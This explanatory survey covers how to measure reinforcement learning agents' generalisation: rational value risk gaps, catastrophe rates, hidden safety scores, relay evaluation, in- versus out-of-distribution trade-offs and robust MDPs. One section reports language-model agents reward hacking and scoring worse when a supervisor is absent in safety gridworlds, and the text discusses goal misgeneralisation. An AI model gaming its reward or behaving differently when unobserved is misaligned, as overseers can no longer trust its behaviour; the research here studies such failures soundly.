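Some safety researchers similarly distinguish between benign and malign failures. In a benign failure, the system cannot handle a new situation and behaves erratically, or an attacker exploits it. The results can still be disastrous if the stakes are high, but the errors do not systematically favour any goal. In a malign failure, the system competently pursues an unintended goal. A failure can have features of both. For example, a system might infer a person's preferences slightly wrongly and then search for the plan that best satisfies the inferred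 preferences. The initial error is benign, but the search favours plans that exploit it.

The remedy depends on whether the agent lacks capability or is pursuing the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. A more accurate model would probably reduce capability failures, but it would also make an agent with the wrong goal better at pursuing that goal.

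### Pricing each action

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measure unreasonable behaviour one action at a time. The measure depends on the true value Q(s, a) of an action a in a state s. This is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it takes a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Q can differ between training and deployment because the environment does. The definitions build on each other:

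- The perfectly rational action in a state is the one with the highest Q in deployment.
- The rational value loss of an action is the Q of the rational action minus the Q of the action taken.
- The expected rational value risk is the sum of the expected losses over the H steps of an episode, in the states the policy reaches in deployment.
- The empirical rational value risk is the same sum in training, with the training values of Q, averaged over the T training episodes.
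- The rational risk gap is the absolute difference between the two risks.

Each loss is the amount by which an action lowers the best return the agent can still expect, so the expected risk equals the policy's regret in deployment. Beyond what ordinary regret provides, an evaluator can see which actions caused the regret and compare it with the same quantity in training.

Suppose a delivery car makes two moves and is either on the road or in a ditch. On the road, it can drive fast for a reward of 1 or slowly for a reward of 0.6. Driving slowly keeps it on the road, but driving fast puts it in the ditch 10 per cent of the time on the dry roads of training and 80 per cent of the time on the icy roads of deployment. Once in the ditch, it stays there and earns nothing.

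Driving fast is always rational on the second move, because no move follows it. In training, driving fast on the first move has a value of 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and driving slowly has a value of 0.6 + 1 = 1.6. In deployment, the value of driving fast on the first move falls to 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2, while the value of driving slowly stays at 1.6. A car that always drives fast therefore makes no mistakes in training but loses 0.4 on its first move in deployment.

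| Car | Risk in training | Risk in deployment | Gap | In the ditch after one icy move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 80% |
| Always slow | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0% |

The slow car loses 0.4 in deployment because it doesn't speed up on its second move. The gap is an absolute difference, so the slow car's gap is nearly as large as the fast car's, even though the slow car behaves better in deployment than in training.

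### Where the gap comes from

Qian and colleagues split the gap into two parts. The extrinsic part, due to the change of environment, is the difference between the average true value of a policy's actions in deployment and the average in training. The intrinsic part, due to learning from a limited number of episodes, is the difference between the average over the actual training episodes and the average the training environment would give in the long run. At each step, each part uses the policy that makes its difference largest, and the gap is at most twice the sum of the two parts.

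For the fast car, the extrinsic part is 0.7 on each move, or 1.4 in total. If the car trained for only ten episodes and happened never to slide, the intrinsic part is 0.1, because the second move was worth 1 on average in those episodes but is worth 0.9 in the long run. The theory then guarantees a gap of at most 3.0, and the actual gap is 0.4.

The general bounds are

extrinsic part ≤ L_s H W_start + H² L_s (L_p + 1) W_moves

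intrinsic part ≤ L_π H √(2 log |A|) + 2C + 3H² √(log(4H/δ) / 2T)

W_start and W_moves are the Wasserstein distances between training and deployment for the starting states and for the results of actions. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The constants L_s, L_p and L_π limit how sharply values change between nearby states, how fast differences in the environment affect the states reached, and how much those states depend on the policy. |A| is the number of actions. C is the Rademacher complexity summed over the steps. Rademacher complexity measures how well the available value functions could fit random noise. The second bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

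More training shrinks the last term of the intrinsic bound but does not change the extrinsic bound. The numerical values of the bounds are of little practical use. With rewards between 0 and 1, episodes of 100 steps, 5,000 training episodes and 95 per cent confidence, the last term alone is about 900, although the total reward for an episode cannot exceed 100. The bounds are more useful for predictions. They suggest that the gap should grow as the environment changes more and shrink if something limits how complicated the value function can be.

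### Taxi and Cliff Walking

Qian and colleagues tested these predictions with DQN in two standard toy environments. In Taxi, which has 500 states, the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. In Cliff Walking, which has 48 states, the agent crosses a grid beside a cliff and loses 100 points if it falls. During training, but not in deployment, the environment replaced 10 per cent of the agent's actions with random ones.

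One way to limit complexity is ℓ2 regularisation, which penalises large weights in the neural network. The table gives averages over five runs for some of the regularisation strengths tested.

| Strength of penalty | Taxi: gap | Taxi: reward | Cliff Walking: gap | Cliff Walking: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | −42.8 | 206.7 | −96.3 |
| 0.00001 | 27.0 | −13.5 | 167.8 | −41.7 |
| 0.0001 | 17.2 | −18.1 | 204.5 | −41.9 |
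| 0.001 | 15.1 | −16.2 | 150.1 | −43.2 |

In both environments, the strongest penalty gave the smallest gap and a much higher reward than no penalty. The unregularised agents were therefore below the frontier, and the gap could be reduced without losing reward. The Taxi result is less certain because the gap without a penalty had a standard deviation of 22.9 across runs. In Cliff Walking, a penalty of 0.0001 more than halved the points lost but left the gap almost unchanged, so reward and gap do not always improve together.

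Two other regularisers worked best, layer normalisation in Taxi and weight normalisation in Cliff Walking. Domain randomisation reduced the gap in both environments. As predicted, the gap grew as the experimenters raised the share of random actions in training from 0 to 70 per cent. Training was noisier than deployment in all these tests, whereas a robot that moves from a tidy simulator to a messy warehouse faces the opposite change.

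### What the rationality measure leaves out

The measure needs the true value function. Qian and colleagues could calculate it exactly because their environments are tiny. For larger ones, they propose using the learning algorithm's estimate of Q during training, and they prove that an estimate with an error of at most ε adds no more than 2Hε to the bound. But with this substitute, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate has an empirical risk of zero, however bad the estimates are. In CoinRun, missing the coin would not have increased a measure based on the critic's estimates.

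The paper calls its perspective "local and immediate" because it judges each move separately. A move's value includes later rewards, but assumes that an agent that knows the environment plays perfectly from then on. The robot zookeeper's peeking therefore counts as a loss, even when peeking is the best policy for a robot that doesn't know the zoo.

The measure also assumes that the reward is right. The fast car and the slow car have the same risk in deployment, although one of them usually ends up in a ditch, because the only penalty for the ditch is the reward the car then misses. Qian and colleagues extend the bound to rewards that differ between training and deployment by up to φ per step, but this adds H(H + 1)φ to it. With H = 100 steps, a difference of 0.01 per step adds 101, which is more than a whole episode can earn.

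A small gap can also be a sign of incompetence, as with the wandering mouse. In a variant of the Cliff Walking experiment, the gap was small early in training because the agent soon fell off the cliff, ending the episode before many losses could add up. The gap grew as the agent learned to avoid the cliff but still didn't reach its target, and shrank only once it could reach it.

### Counting catastrophes

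Kenton and colleagues measured unreasonable behaviour more directly. They defined touching the lava as a catastrophe and reported how often it happened in unseen levels, alongside the percentage of levels solved. They counted running out of time as an acceptable failure.

In a grid environment, DQN agents still ran into lava in unseen levels after training on 1,000 levels. One remedy was to add a blocker, a separate network trained to recognise and veto fatal actions. Agents with a blocker had fewer catastrophes than plain DQN, but they also solved fewer levels when the training set contained more than 100 levels, possibly because the blocker vetoed safe actions too. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding lava would accept this trade-off, but the average return would not show it.

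In CoinRun, combining five agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes. OATML, the Oxford research group that ran the study, points out that an agent can take about five steps to land in the lava after a jump and cannot avoid it once in the air. Combining agents may also make successive actions less coherent.

A catastrophe rate distinguishes harm from harmless failure, which the return may not do. But an agent that never moves has a catastrophe rate of zero, so the rate means little without the percentage of levels solved. The rate also includes only catastrophes that someone listed in advance. The test levels in this study came from the same distribution as the training levels, so its rates are in-distribution results.

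### Scores the agent cannot see

When the reward leaves something out, an evaluator can use a second score. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a set of small environments, each with a reward R that the agent receives and a performance function R* that it never observes. R* measures both how well the agent does the task and how safely it behaves.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes two examples. In one, a box blocks the direct path to the goal, and R* includes a penalty for irreversibly pushing it into a corner. In the other, an item on the path adds 5 points to R but makes 90 per cent of the agent's later actions random. R* subtracts those 5 points.

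The two scores can differ a lot. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that language models in the box environment averaged 32.3 on the visible reward and 22.8 on the hidden one. In an environment that tests how agents behave when their supervisor is absent, they averaged 25.8 and 12.3. The hidden score was higher in a test of whether agents let people interrupt them, where they averaged −1.6 on the visible reward and 41.3 on the hidden one. An evaluator who saw only the visible reward in that test would have marked the agents down for behaviour that the designers wanted.

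A hidden score can reveal reward hacking and side effects, but only those the designer thought to include. It also combines safety and performance in a single number, so, as *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes, an agent that stays safe by doing nothing may score lower on R* than one that reaches its objective unsafely. Some later evaluations score safety and helpfulness separately. In the CoinRun experiment, the reward was already correct, so a hidden copy of it would have shown that the agent was failing, but not that it was competently running to the wrong place.

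### Taking over from a stranger

An agent can also meet unfamiliar situations in an unchanged environment. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, give the example of a self-driving system that takes over from a human in the middle of a journey. Their test, relay evaluation, starts an agent from states that other, independently trained agents reached during successful runs. Because those agents went on to succeed, a failure is hard to blame on an impossible starting point.

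They trained 160 agents to control four kinds of simulated robot. On the humanoid, which was the hardest to balance, PPO agents failed in 3.9 per cent of ordinary tests but in 81.6 per cent of relay tests, which started from the states of other PPO agents. For SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm whose objective includes an entropy bonus, the failure rate rose from 0.9 to 38.0 per cent. Each agent had learned to balance in its own posture and often fell when it started from another agent's. Four-legged robots rarely fell in either test. Agents trained to be robust to small errors in what they observe still failed in 77 per cent of relay tests with one another on the humanoid.

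Lan and colleagues then changed SAC's training so that many episodes started from states the agent had visited earlier in training, favouring those where it now predicted low returns. The relay failure rate on the humanoid fell from 38.0 to 5.8 per cent. The average return in ordinary tests rose from 5,650 to 5,899, so the gain in robustness did not reduce normal performance.

Relay evaluation finds agents that have learned one narrow way of doing a task. However, it covers only the states that the stranger agents reach, and it counts as failures only events that end the episode, such as falls. Lan and colleagues left out one standard robot because its simulator keeps running after a fall. The test would also miss goal misgeneralisation. A CoinRun agent that took over halfway through a level would run to the right and survive, and surviving is enough to pass.

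### How to report a result

Each measure misses something, so a report on an agent's generalisation needs several of them. It should give the in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores side by side and specify what changed between the two test conditions. Without both scores, a reader cannot tell whether a method raised one score while lowering the other or improved a bad agent.

An evaluation should also report the worst results and the number of tests. If an agent has no catastrophes in 1,000 independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as three in every 1,000 uses (at 95 per cent confidence). Averages over several training runs can also hide bad runs. The SAC agents' relay failure rate averaged 38.0 per cent with a standard deviation of 33.9 percentage points, so some agents were far less reliable than the average suggests.

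Finally, an evaluation should report how the agent fails. Suppose two agents each collect the moved coin in 30 out of 100 CoinRun levels, and so average 3 points out of 10. The first dies in the remaining 70 levels, while the second runs past the coin and safely reaches the far wall. More training on the original levels might teach the first agent to survive, but it would give the second no reason to go back for the coin.

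## Whether higher training scores go with worse results elsewhere

Researchers can plot many trained systems as points on a graph, with in-distribution score on the horizontal axis and out-of-distribution score on the vertical axis. If the points rise from left to right, systems that do better in training also tend to do better elsewhere. If they fall, a trade-off is one possible explanation. Researchers first made such plots for supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict the labels people have attached to examples. The score there is accuracy, the percentage of labels the model gets right.

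### Classifiers of images and text

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually have higher out-of-distribution accuracy too. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues reported an almost linear relation between the two, after rescaling both, on nearly every image benchmark they examined. A large 2022 study by Florian Wenzel and colleagues found more mixed results. On some datasets the two accuracies rose together. On others, models with equal in-distribution accuracy differed widely out of distribution, every model failed out of distribution, or there was no clear pattern. The study found no dataset where out-of-distribution accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose, and Wenzel and colleagues advised people who want robust models to concentrate on in-distribution accuracy.

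Teney, Lin and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), argue that earlier studies missed the inverse correlation because of how they chose their models. They used Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images that includes test images from a hospital that supplied no training images. They retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks, each with ten random seeds and for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 models. They trained another 24,000 with a penalty that pushes models to rely on different features of the image.

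For nearly all of the ten networks, training for more epochs slightly raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy at the new hospital. In the more varied set of 24,000 models, out-of-distribution accuracy clearly rose with in-distribution accuracy at first and then fell.

Teney and colleagues then replotted only those of the 1,000 ordinary models that were trained for exactly ten epochs, with all ten networks on one graph. The falling lines disappeared, leaving the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had seen. Fixing the number of epochs had removed the variation within each network, and pooling the networks had added large differences between them. Some studies make the problem worse by discarding every model whose in-distribution accuracy is below the maximum, which removes any model that is more robust but less accurate in-distribution.

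Teney and colleagues tested five further datasets and found that out-of-distribution accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose in four of them, though the size of the effect varied. Among models that classify yearbook portraits from different periods, the two accuracies mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models. Among models that detect toxic comments, the trade-off was minimal when only the last layer was retrained and larger when the whole network was.

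A theorem in the paper attributes the falling pattern to spurious features, which predict the answer well in training but mislead elsewhere. Suppose a model has to estimate the weight of parcels. An estimate from size alone has a mean squared error of 1 at every depot. Each parcel also has a handwritten weight on its label, and at the training depot the error in these labels has a variance of 0.25. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate in training gives the size a weight of 0.2 and the label a weight of 0.8. Its mean squared error is

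0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.20

At a careless depot, where the labels' error has a variance of 9, the same estimate has an error of

0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 9 = 5.80

Using the label therefore cuts the error from 1 to 0.2 in training but raises it from 1 to 5.8 at the careless depot. It raises the error only where the variance exceeds 1.5, which is why the theorem requires a large enough change between the two distributions. Training on more parcels from the same depot would not help, because their labels would still be good.

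Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how often out-of-distribution accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises. They also note that the best methods on Camelyon17, which build in extra knowledge of the task, beat all their models on both accuracies. The falling lines therefore reflect the limits of one kind of network trained in one way, rather than the limits of the task.

A positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance can also be misleading. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that it often results from pooling different kinds of test example. Their method, OODSelect, searches a test set for subsets in which the correlation does not hold. *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, MIT EECS's account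 of the work, gives the example of models that diagnose illness from chest X-rays. Some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75 per cent of the patients at another, although their average there was high. Such a search could find a few bad subsets by chance, but the examples in these subsets had something recognisable in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that out-of-distribution accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy on many popular benchmarks because their test sets don't change spurious correlations in ways that would hurt a model relying on them. Such results are therefore little evidence about agents like the CoinRun ones, which failed because that kind of change occurred.

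### A correlation is not a frontier

Suppose someone trains a small, a medium and a large network, and saves a copy of each, called a checkpoint, at three stages of training. Each cell of this invented table gives a checkpoint's in-distribution accuracy followed by its out-of-distribution accuracy, in per cent.

| Network | Early checkpoint | Middle checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
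| Small | 50 / 38 | 54 / 35 | 58 / 32 |
| Medium | 64 / 53 | 68 / 50 | 72 / 47 |
| Large | 78 / 68 | 82 / 65 | 86 / 62 |

Across the nine checkpoints, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is 0.89. But every network's out-of-distribution accuracy falls as its training continues. The correlation is positive only because larger networks score higher on both.

The large network's three checkpoints form the frontier, since each beats all six others on both scores. From the early to the late checkpoint, the in-distribution score rises by 8 points and the out-of-distribution score falls by 6. The straight line that best fits all nine checkpoints would predict a rise of more than 7 points in the out-of-distribution score.

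If the experimenter keeps only the late checkpoints, the three remaining points lie exactly on a rising straight line, which hides the decline within each network. The correlation can also stay high when there is no trade-off. A fourth network that scored 88 and 70 would beat all nine checkpoints on both scores, leaving a single point on the frontier, but the correlation would only rise from 0.89 to 0.91.

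One way to avoid this problem is to vary the training of a single model and measure how both scores change. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, varying the proportion of examples that contained a misleading cue. As that proportion rose, both models got better at images with kinds of misleading cues they had not seen, and worse at images without misleading cues. Differences in general quality between models cannot explain this result, because each model is compared with itself.

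### Agents that learned and agents that didn't

Reinforcement learning is especially prone to this problem, because some training runs fail altogether. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) compared algorithms on six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or making a one-legged robot travel 20 metres. Each task had three versions. In the fixed version, physical properties such as friction never changed. In the varied version, the simulator drew these properties at random from a range around the fixed values, and in the extreme version it drew them from outside that range. For the one-legged robot, friction was 0.8 in the fixed version, 0.5 to 1.1 in the varied one, and either 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 in the extreme one.

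The study reports three scores:

- Default is the success rate after training and testing on the fixed version.
- Interpolation is the success rate after training and testing on the varied version.
- Extrapolation is the geometric mean of three success rates: trained on fixed and tested on varied, trained on fixed and tested on extreme, and trained on varied and tested on extreme.

Packer and colleagues tested two plain algorithms, PPO and A2C, alone and combined with two schemes meant to improve generalisation. EPOpt concentrates on the environments where the agent does worst, and RL² gives the agent a memory of recent episodes so that it can adapt. With different network types, this made ten combinations. Only four of them succeeded more than half the time on Default:

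| Combination | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| A2C, recurrent network | 81.3 | 72.2 | 60.8 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| PPO with EPOpt | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |

The correlation between Default and Extrapolation is 0.98 across all ten combinations, but 0.24 across the four in the table. The first figure is high mainly because some combinations learned the tasks and others didn't. The three combinations with the highest Extrapolation scores rank in the opposite order on Default, as they would on a trade-off frontier, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. PPO with EPOpt, for example, had a standard deviation of 8.1 points on Default and 5.8 on Extrapolation.

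Packer and colleagues concluded that plain algorithms generalised better than the specialised schemes. This is mostly because the schemes often failed to learn at all. A2C with EPOpt succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time even on Default, so it hadn't traded training performance for robustness. When EPOpt worked, with PPO and an ordinary feed-forward network, it raised all three averages, although it generalised worse than plain PPO in three of the six tasks.

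The study could easily have missed a trade-off. For each algorithm and each version of a task, the experimenters chose the training settings with the highest success rate on that same version, which excluded any setting that gave up some training success for better extrapolation. Default and Extrapolation are also not two scores of the same policy, because Extrapolation includes agents trained on the varied version. Packer and colleagues also noticed that agents trained on the varied version sometimes did better on the fixed version than agents trained on the fixed version itself.

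### Ten thousand robot policies

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, trained 11,520 policies to control a simulated robot finger that had to reach a cube or push it to a target. Nearly all the policies learned their task, so failed runs could not produce the paper's correlations. Each policy received camera images through an encoder, a pretrained network that compresses an image into ten numbers. The 240 encoders were trained on images of cubes in eight colours, but the policies were trained with only four of those colours.

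Policies that earned more reward in training also tended to earn more with the other four colours, which the encoder had seen but the policy had not. With colours that neither had seen, the correlation disappeared. A lack of variation in the training rewards can't explain this, because the same rewards predicted performance with the four colours the encoder had seen. This is not a trade-off, since policies with higher training rewards did no worse with the colours that were new to both.

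The best predictor of a policy's reward with unfamiliar colours was how accurately a small network could infer the cube's position and similar facts from the encoder's output on unfamiliar images. This test takes about a thousandth of the computation needed to train a policy to reach the cube. Träuble and colleagues also ran 960 of the policies on a real robot without further training. Those that did well with unfamiliar colours in simulation tended to do well on the robot too.

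The study covers one robot, two tasks, one family of encoders and one reinforcement learning algorithm (SAC). The changes were mostly in what the agent saw. The robot still has to reach a cube of a new colour in the same way, so the tests did not include a proxy goal that stops working.

### The indoor-training effect

Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found in *The Indoor-Training Effect* that training an agent in the noisy environment where it will work is not always best. They built 60 variants of simplified versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. In some, they added noise to the probabilities of what happens next, so that a ghost in Pac-Man might occasionally make a jump that the normal rules forbid. They then compared two agents in the same noisy game, one trained in that game and the other in the version without noise.

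In many variants, the agent trained without noise scored higher than the agent trained with it. The gap lasted until training ended at 1,000 episodes, and the results are averaged over 500 agents. Agents trained with ordinary ghosts could also beat agents trained with teleporting ghosts in games where the ghosts teleport. Bono and colleagues compare this to a tennis player who learns the basic strokes indoors, away from the wind.

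The effect tended to occur when both agents had tried much the same actions in the same states during training. When their experience differed more, the agent trained in the noisy game usually won, as one would expect if the other agent had never met some of the situations in the test. (The paper also gives rank correlations of 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong between this difference in experience and the noise-free agent's lead. With the lead defined in that way, the correlations should be negative.)

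The indoor-training effect is not evidence of a trade-off. If the agent trained in the noisy game scores lower there than the agent trained without noise, it has not found the best policy for its own training environment, because switching to the other agent's policy would raise its in-distribution score. The noise made learning harder, and 1,000 episodes were not enough to overcome that.

Most of the agents were also very simple, storing a separate value for each action in each state. A smaller check on Pac-Man with DQN, which uses a neural network, gave consistent results, but Bono and colleagues say it is unclear how far the conclusions extend to deep reinforcement learning. Simpler training conditions are not always better, since Packer and colleagues occasionally saw a benefit from training on varied physics.

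### One model before and after training

Recent studies of large pretrained models often test the same model before and after reinforcement learning, which avoids comparing models of unequal quality. The results depend on what changes between training and test. *π_RL* (2025) fine-tuned robot policies that take images and written instructions as input. The improvement from training carried over in two simulators, where the test changed mainly the surroundings. In a third, where the test used different manipulation tasks, performance fluctuated without improving much.

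*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained small language models on questions about what the characters in a story know and believe. The models improved a lot on the kinds of question used in training. On one benchmark kept out of training, every trained model scored between 56.9 and 61.8 per cent, against 59.2 per cent for the untrained model. The worst result was a fall from 27 to 14.5 per cent on another benchmark. Most of the models had specialised without getting much worse elsewhere, so a trade-off could explain only the cases where scores fell.

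*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) reports an experiment on a language model built to mix 20 policies, each of which answers questions from only some of six sets. Reinforcement learning on 4,800 questions from three of the sets raised accuracy on those sets to about 60 per cent, while accuracy on the other three fell to zero, although all six required the same abilities. Only one of the 20 policies answered all three training sets, and training made the model use that policy all the time. The experiment shows that training scores can rise while performance elsewhere fails completely, but the experimenters deliberately built the conflict into the model, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary models.

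### Choosing a checkpoint

A training run produces many checkpoints, and a common rule is to use the one with the highest score on fresh examples from the training distribution. In the invented table, this rule picks the right network for use elsewhere but not its best checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint has an out-of-distribution accuracy of 62 per cent, while another checkpoint of the same network reaches 68 per cent.

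The rule for choosing among trained models can matter as much as the training method. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets, using three selection rules. They found that careful ordinary training performed as well as the best specialised methods, and they argue that a method for generalising to new distributions is incomplete without a rule for choosing among its models. Teney and colleagues object that if the rule is based only on in-distribution accuracy, the comparison cannot reveal a method whose benefits require giving up some of that accuracy.

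Early stopping means ending training before the training score peaks, or going back to a checkpoint from before that point. To test directly for a trade-off within one run, an experimenter can score every checkpoint on both distributions and compare where the two scores peak. If the out-of-distribution score peaks first, training past that peak raises the in-distribution score while lowering the out-of-distribution score. Teney and colleagues found such separate peaks when they retrained whole networks to detect toxic comments. If both scores peak together, stopping earlier makes the model worse on both distributions.

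This test covers only the policies from a single training run. A CoinRun agent that learns from the start to run to the right may have no checkpoint that goes for the coin, so stopping early would produce a less skilled agent with the same wrong goal.

Deciding when to stop training also requires enough examples from outside the training distribution. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), most datasets had only two examples of each minority group for choosing between models, and the resulting scores were sometimes misleading about which settings were best. A model that is right half the time on such a group has a one in four chance of getting both examples right. Among 20 such models with independent errors, the chance that at least one gets both right is over 99 per cent. An experimenter who picks the best of many checkpoints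 should therefore test it again on new examples, preferably from a different distribution.

Methods that predict accuracy from unlabelled examples would avoid some of this work, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current ones fail on datasets where groups differ through strong spurious correlations. The training score is also least reliable on these datasets.

If training scores correlate positively with scores elsewhere, someone choosing among systems much like those already tested has reason to prefer a higher training score. Without a positive correlation, they have reason to measure something else. Neither result shows whether the best of those systems could do better elsewhere by giving up some of its training score. Testing that requires varying how the best systems are trained and comparing their scores in training and elsewhere.

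## Training against the worst case

A designer who does not know exactly which environment an agent will face can train it for the worst plausible one. The resulting policy may earn less reward than an ordinary one if the environment turns out as expected. In small problems, the designer can calculate the difference.

### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust Markov decision process starts from a nominal model, which is the designer's best estimate of how the environment responds to each action. The designer then adds an uncertainty set 𝒰, which contains the nominal model and the other models the agent should be ready for. If V(π; P) is the expected return of policy π when the environment follows model P, the robust policy is the one with the highest value of

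the minimum of V(π; P) over all models P in 𝒰

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a zero-sum game. One player chooses the policy, and the other looks for the model in the set that gives that policy the lowest return.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the Bellman equation defines the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, for the best available action. The robust version, given by Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, uses the least favourable probabilities for the next state:

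v(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ × min over p in 𝒰(s, a) of [p(s₁)v(s₁) + p(s₂)v(s₂) + …] }

Here 𝒰(s, a) is the set of possible probability distributions over the next state after action a in state s. An algorithm can start with any guess for v and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge.

For the delivery car, the nominal model could be the dry road, where driving fast on the first move has a 10 per cent chance of putting the car in the ditch. The uncertainty set could then contain every model in which this chance is between 10 per cent and the icy road's 80 per cent. Driving fast first is worth 1.9 in the nominal model and 1.2 in the worst model, while driving slowly first is worth 1.6 in every model. The robust policy is therefore to drive slowly first and then fast.

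If the set stopped at 30 per cent, driving fast would be worth at least 1.7, and the robust policy would be the same as the ordinary one. The two policies differ only if the set extends beyond 40 per cent.

### The price of robustness

*On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues, 2025) defines the price of robustness as the performance a robust solution loses in the nominal scenario. For the car, this price is 1.9 − 1.6 = 0.3, while the worst-case return rises by 0.4, from 1.2 to 1.6. The price cannot be negative, because the ordinary policy is by definition the best one in the nominal model.

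Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much weight the operator gives to the worst case. Suppose action A earns a reward of 10 normally and 2 at worst, while action B earns 8 normally and 7 at worst. If the worst case has weight w, the weighted average is 10 − 8w for A and 8 − w for B, so B is better if w is greater than 2/7, or about 29 per cent. In general, the break-even weight is the normal-case loss divided by the sum of that loss and the worst-case gain. This is 2/(2 + 5) for the two actions and 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4), or 43 per cent, for the car.

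A robust policy ignores this weight. It chooses B even if the worst case has a probability of one in a million, as long as the uncertainty set includes that case. The policy's behaviour therefore depends heavily on the choice of set.

### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for each action in each state. This is valid if the uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular, meaning that the transition probabilities for one state-action pair do not restrict those for any other.

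The rectangularity assumption can make a policy too cautious. Suppose a courier can cycle to a customer and back on a day when the wind will blow steadily from either the east or the west. A leg with a tailwind earns 5 and a leg with a headwind earns 1, so the round trip earns 6 whichever way the wind blows. A rectangular set lets the wind vary separately on each leg, so its worst case is a headwind both ways, which would earn 2 but cannot occur. If taking the bus earns 4, the robust policy takes the bus and earns 2 less than it would by cycling.

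Designers accept this because the alternative is often infeasible to compute. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) notes that with general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every large problem. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), an introduction to the field, still presents rectangularity as the standard way to make the calculation feasible.

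A looser assumption, s-rectangularity, keeps states independent but allows the transition probabilities for different actions in the same state to be linked. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the best policy may then not be deterministic. Randomising can help because the opponent may have to split a limited disturbance among the actions.

Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022) proved in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* that, for some simple (s, a)-rectangular sets, the robust problem is equivalent to an ordinary one with a penalty on each action. The penalty grows with the uncertainty about the action's results and with the differences between state values. For example, if the opponent can move 10 per cent of the probability from a next state worth 50 to one worth 0, the penalty is 5γ. With s-rectangular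 sets, the penalty also depends on how concentrated the policy's choices are, much as an entropy bonus does.

### Two measured prices

Goyal and Grand-Clement calculated the price of robustness for a machine that wears out in eight stages. At each stage, the operator can repair it or leave it alone. They scaled the rewards so that the ordinary policy earns 100 in the nominal model, and they compared two uncertainty sets:

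- In the linked set, the probabilities for every state and action are fixed mixtures of 12 shared distributions, and only those 12 can vary. One change can therefore affect many states at once.
- In the separate set, which is s-rectangular, the probabilities for each state vary independently of those for other states.

Both sets limit the change in any single probability to τ. They also limit the total change to about 3.2τ for each shared distribution in the linked set and about 4.5τ for each state in the separate set.

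| τ | Linked set: robust policy, nominal | Linked set: robust policy, worst | Separate set: robust policy, nominal | Separate set: robust policy, worst | Separate set: ordinary policy, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100.00 | 94.40 | 99.28 | 91.90 | 91.74 |
| 0.07 | 100.00 | 92.21 | 98.53 | 89.09 | 88.56 |
| 0.09 | 100.00 | 90.04 | 97.81 | 86.62 | 85.46 |

The robust policy for the linked set was identical to the ordinary policy, so it kept the nominal reward of 100 but was no more robust. Its higher worst-case figures do not show that it is more robust than the other policy, because each worst case is a minimum over a different set.

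For the separate set with τ = 0.09, the robust policy loses 2.19 points in the nominal model and gains 1.16 in the worst case. This is worthwhile only for an operator who gives the worst case a weight of more than 65 per cent. With τ = 0.05, the break-even weight is 82 per cent.

Goyal and Grand-Clement also tested both robust policies on 10,000 random models in which every probability was within 0.09 of its nominal value. The separate-set policy had an average return of 95.8, compared with 97.6 for the linked-set policy, which is also the ordinary policy. The separate-set policy therefore had a lower average return in changed environments as well as in the nominal one.

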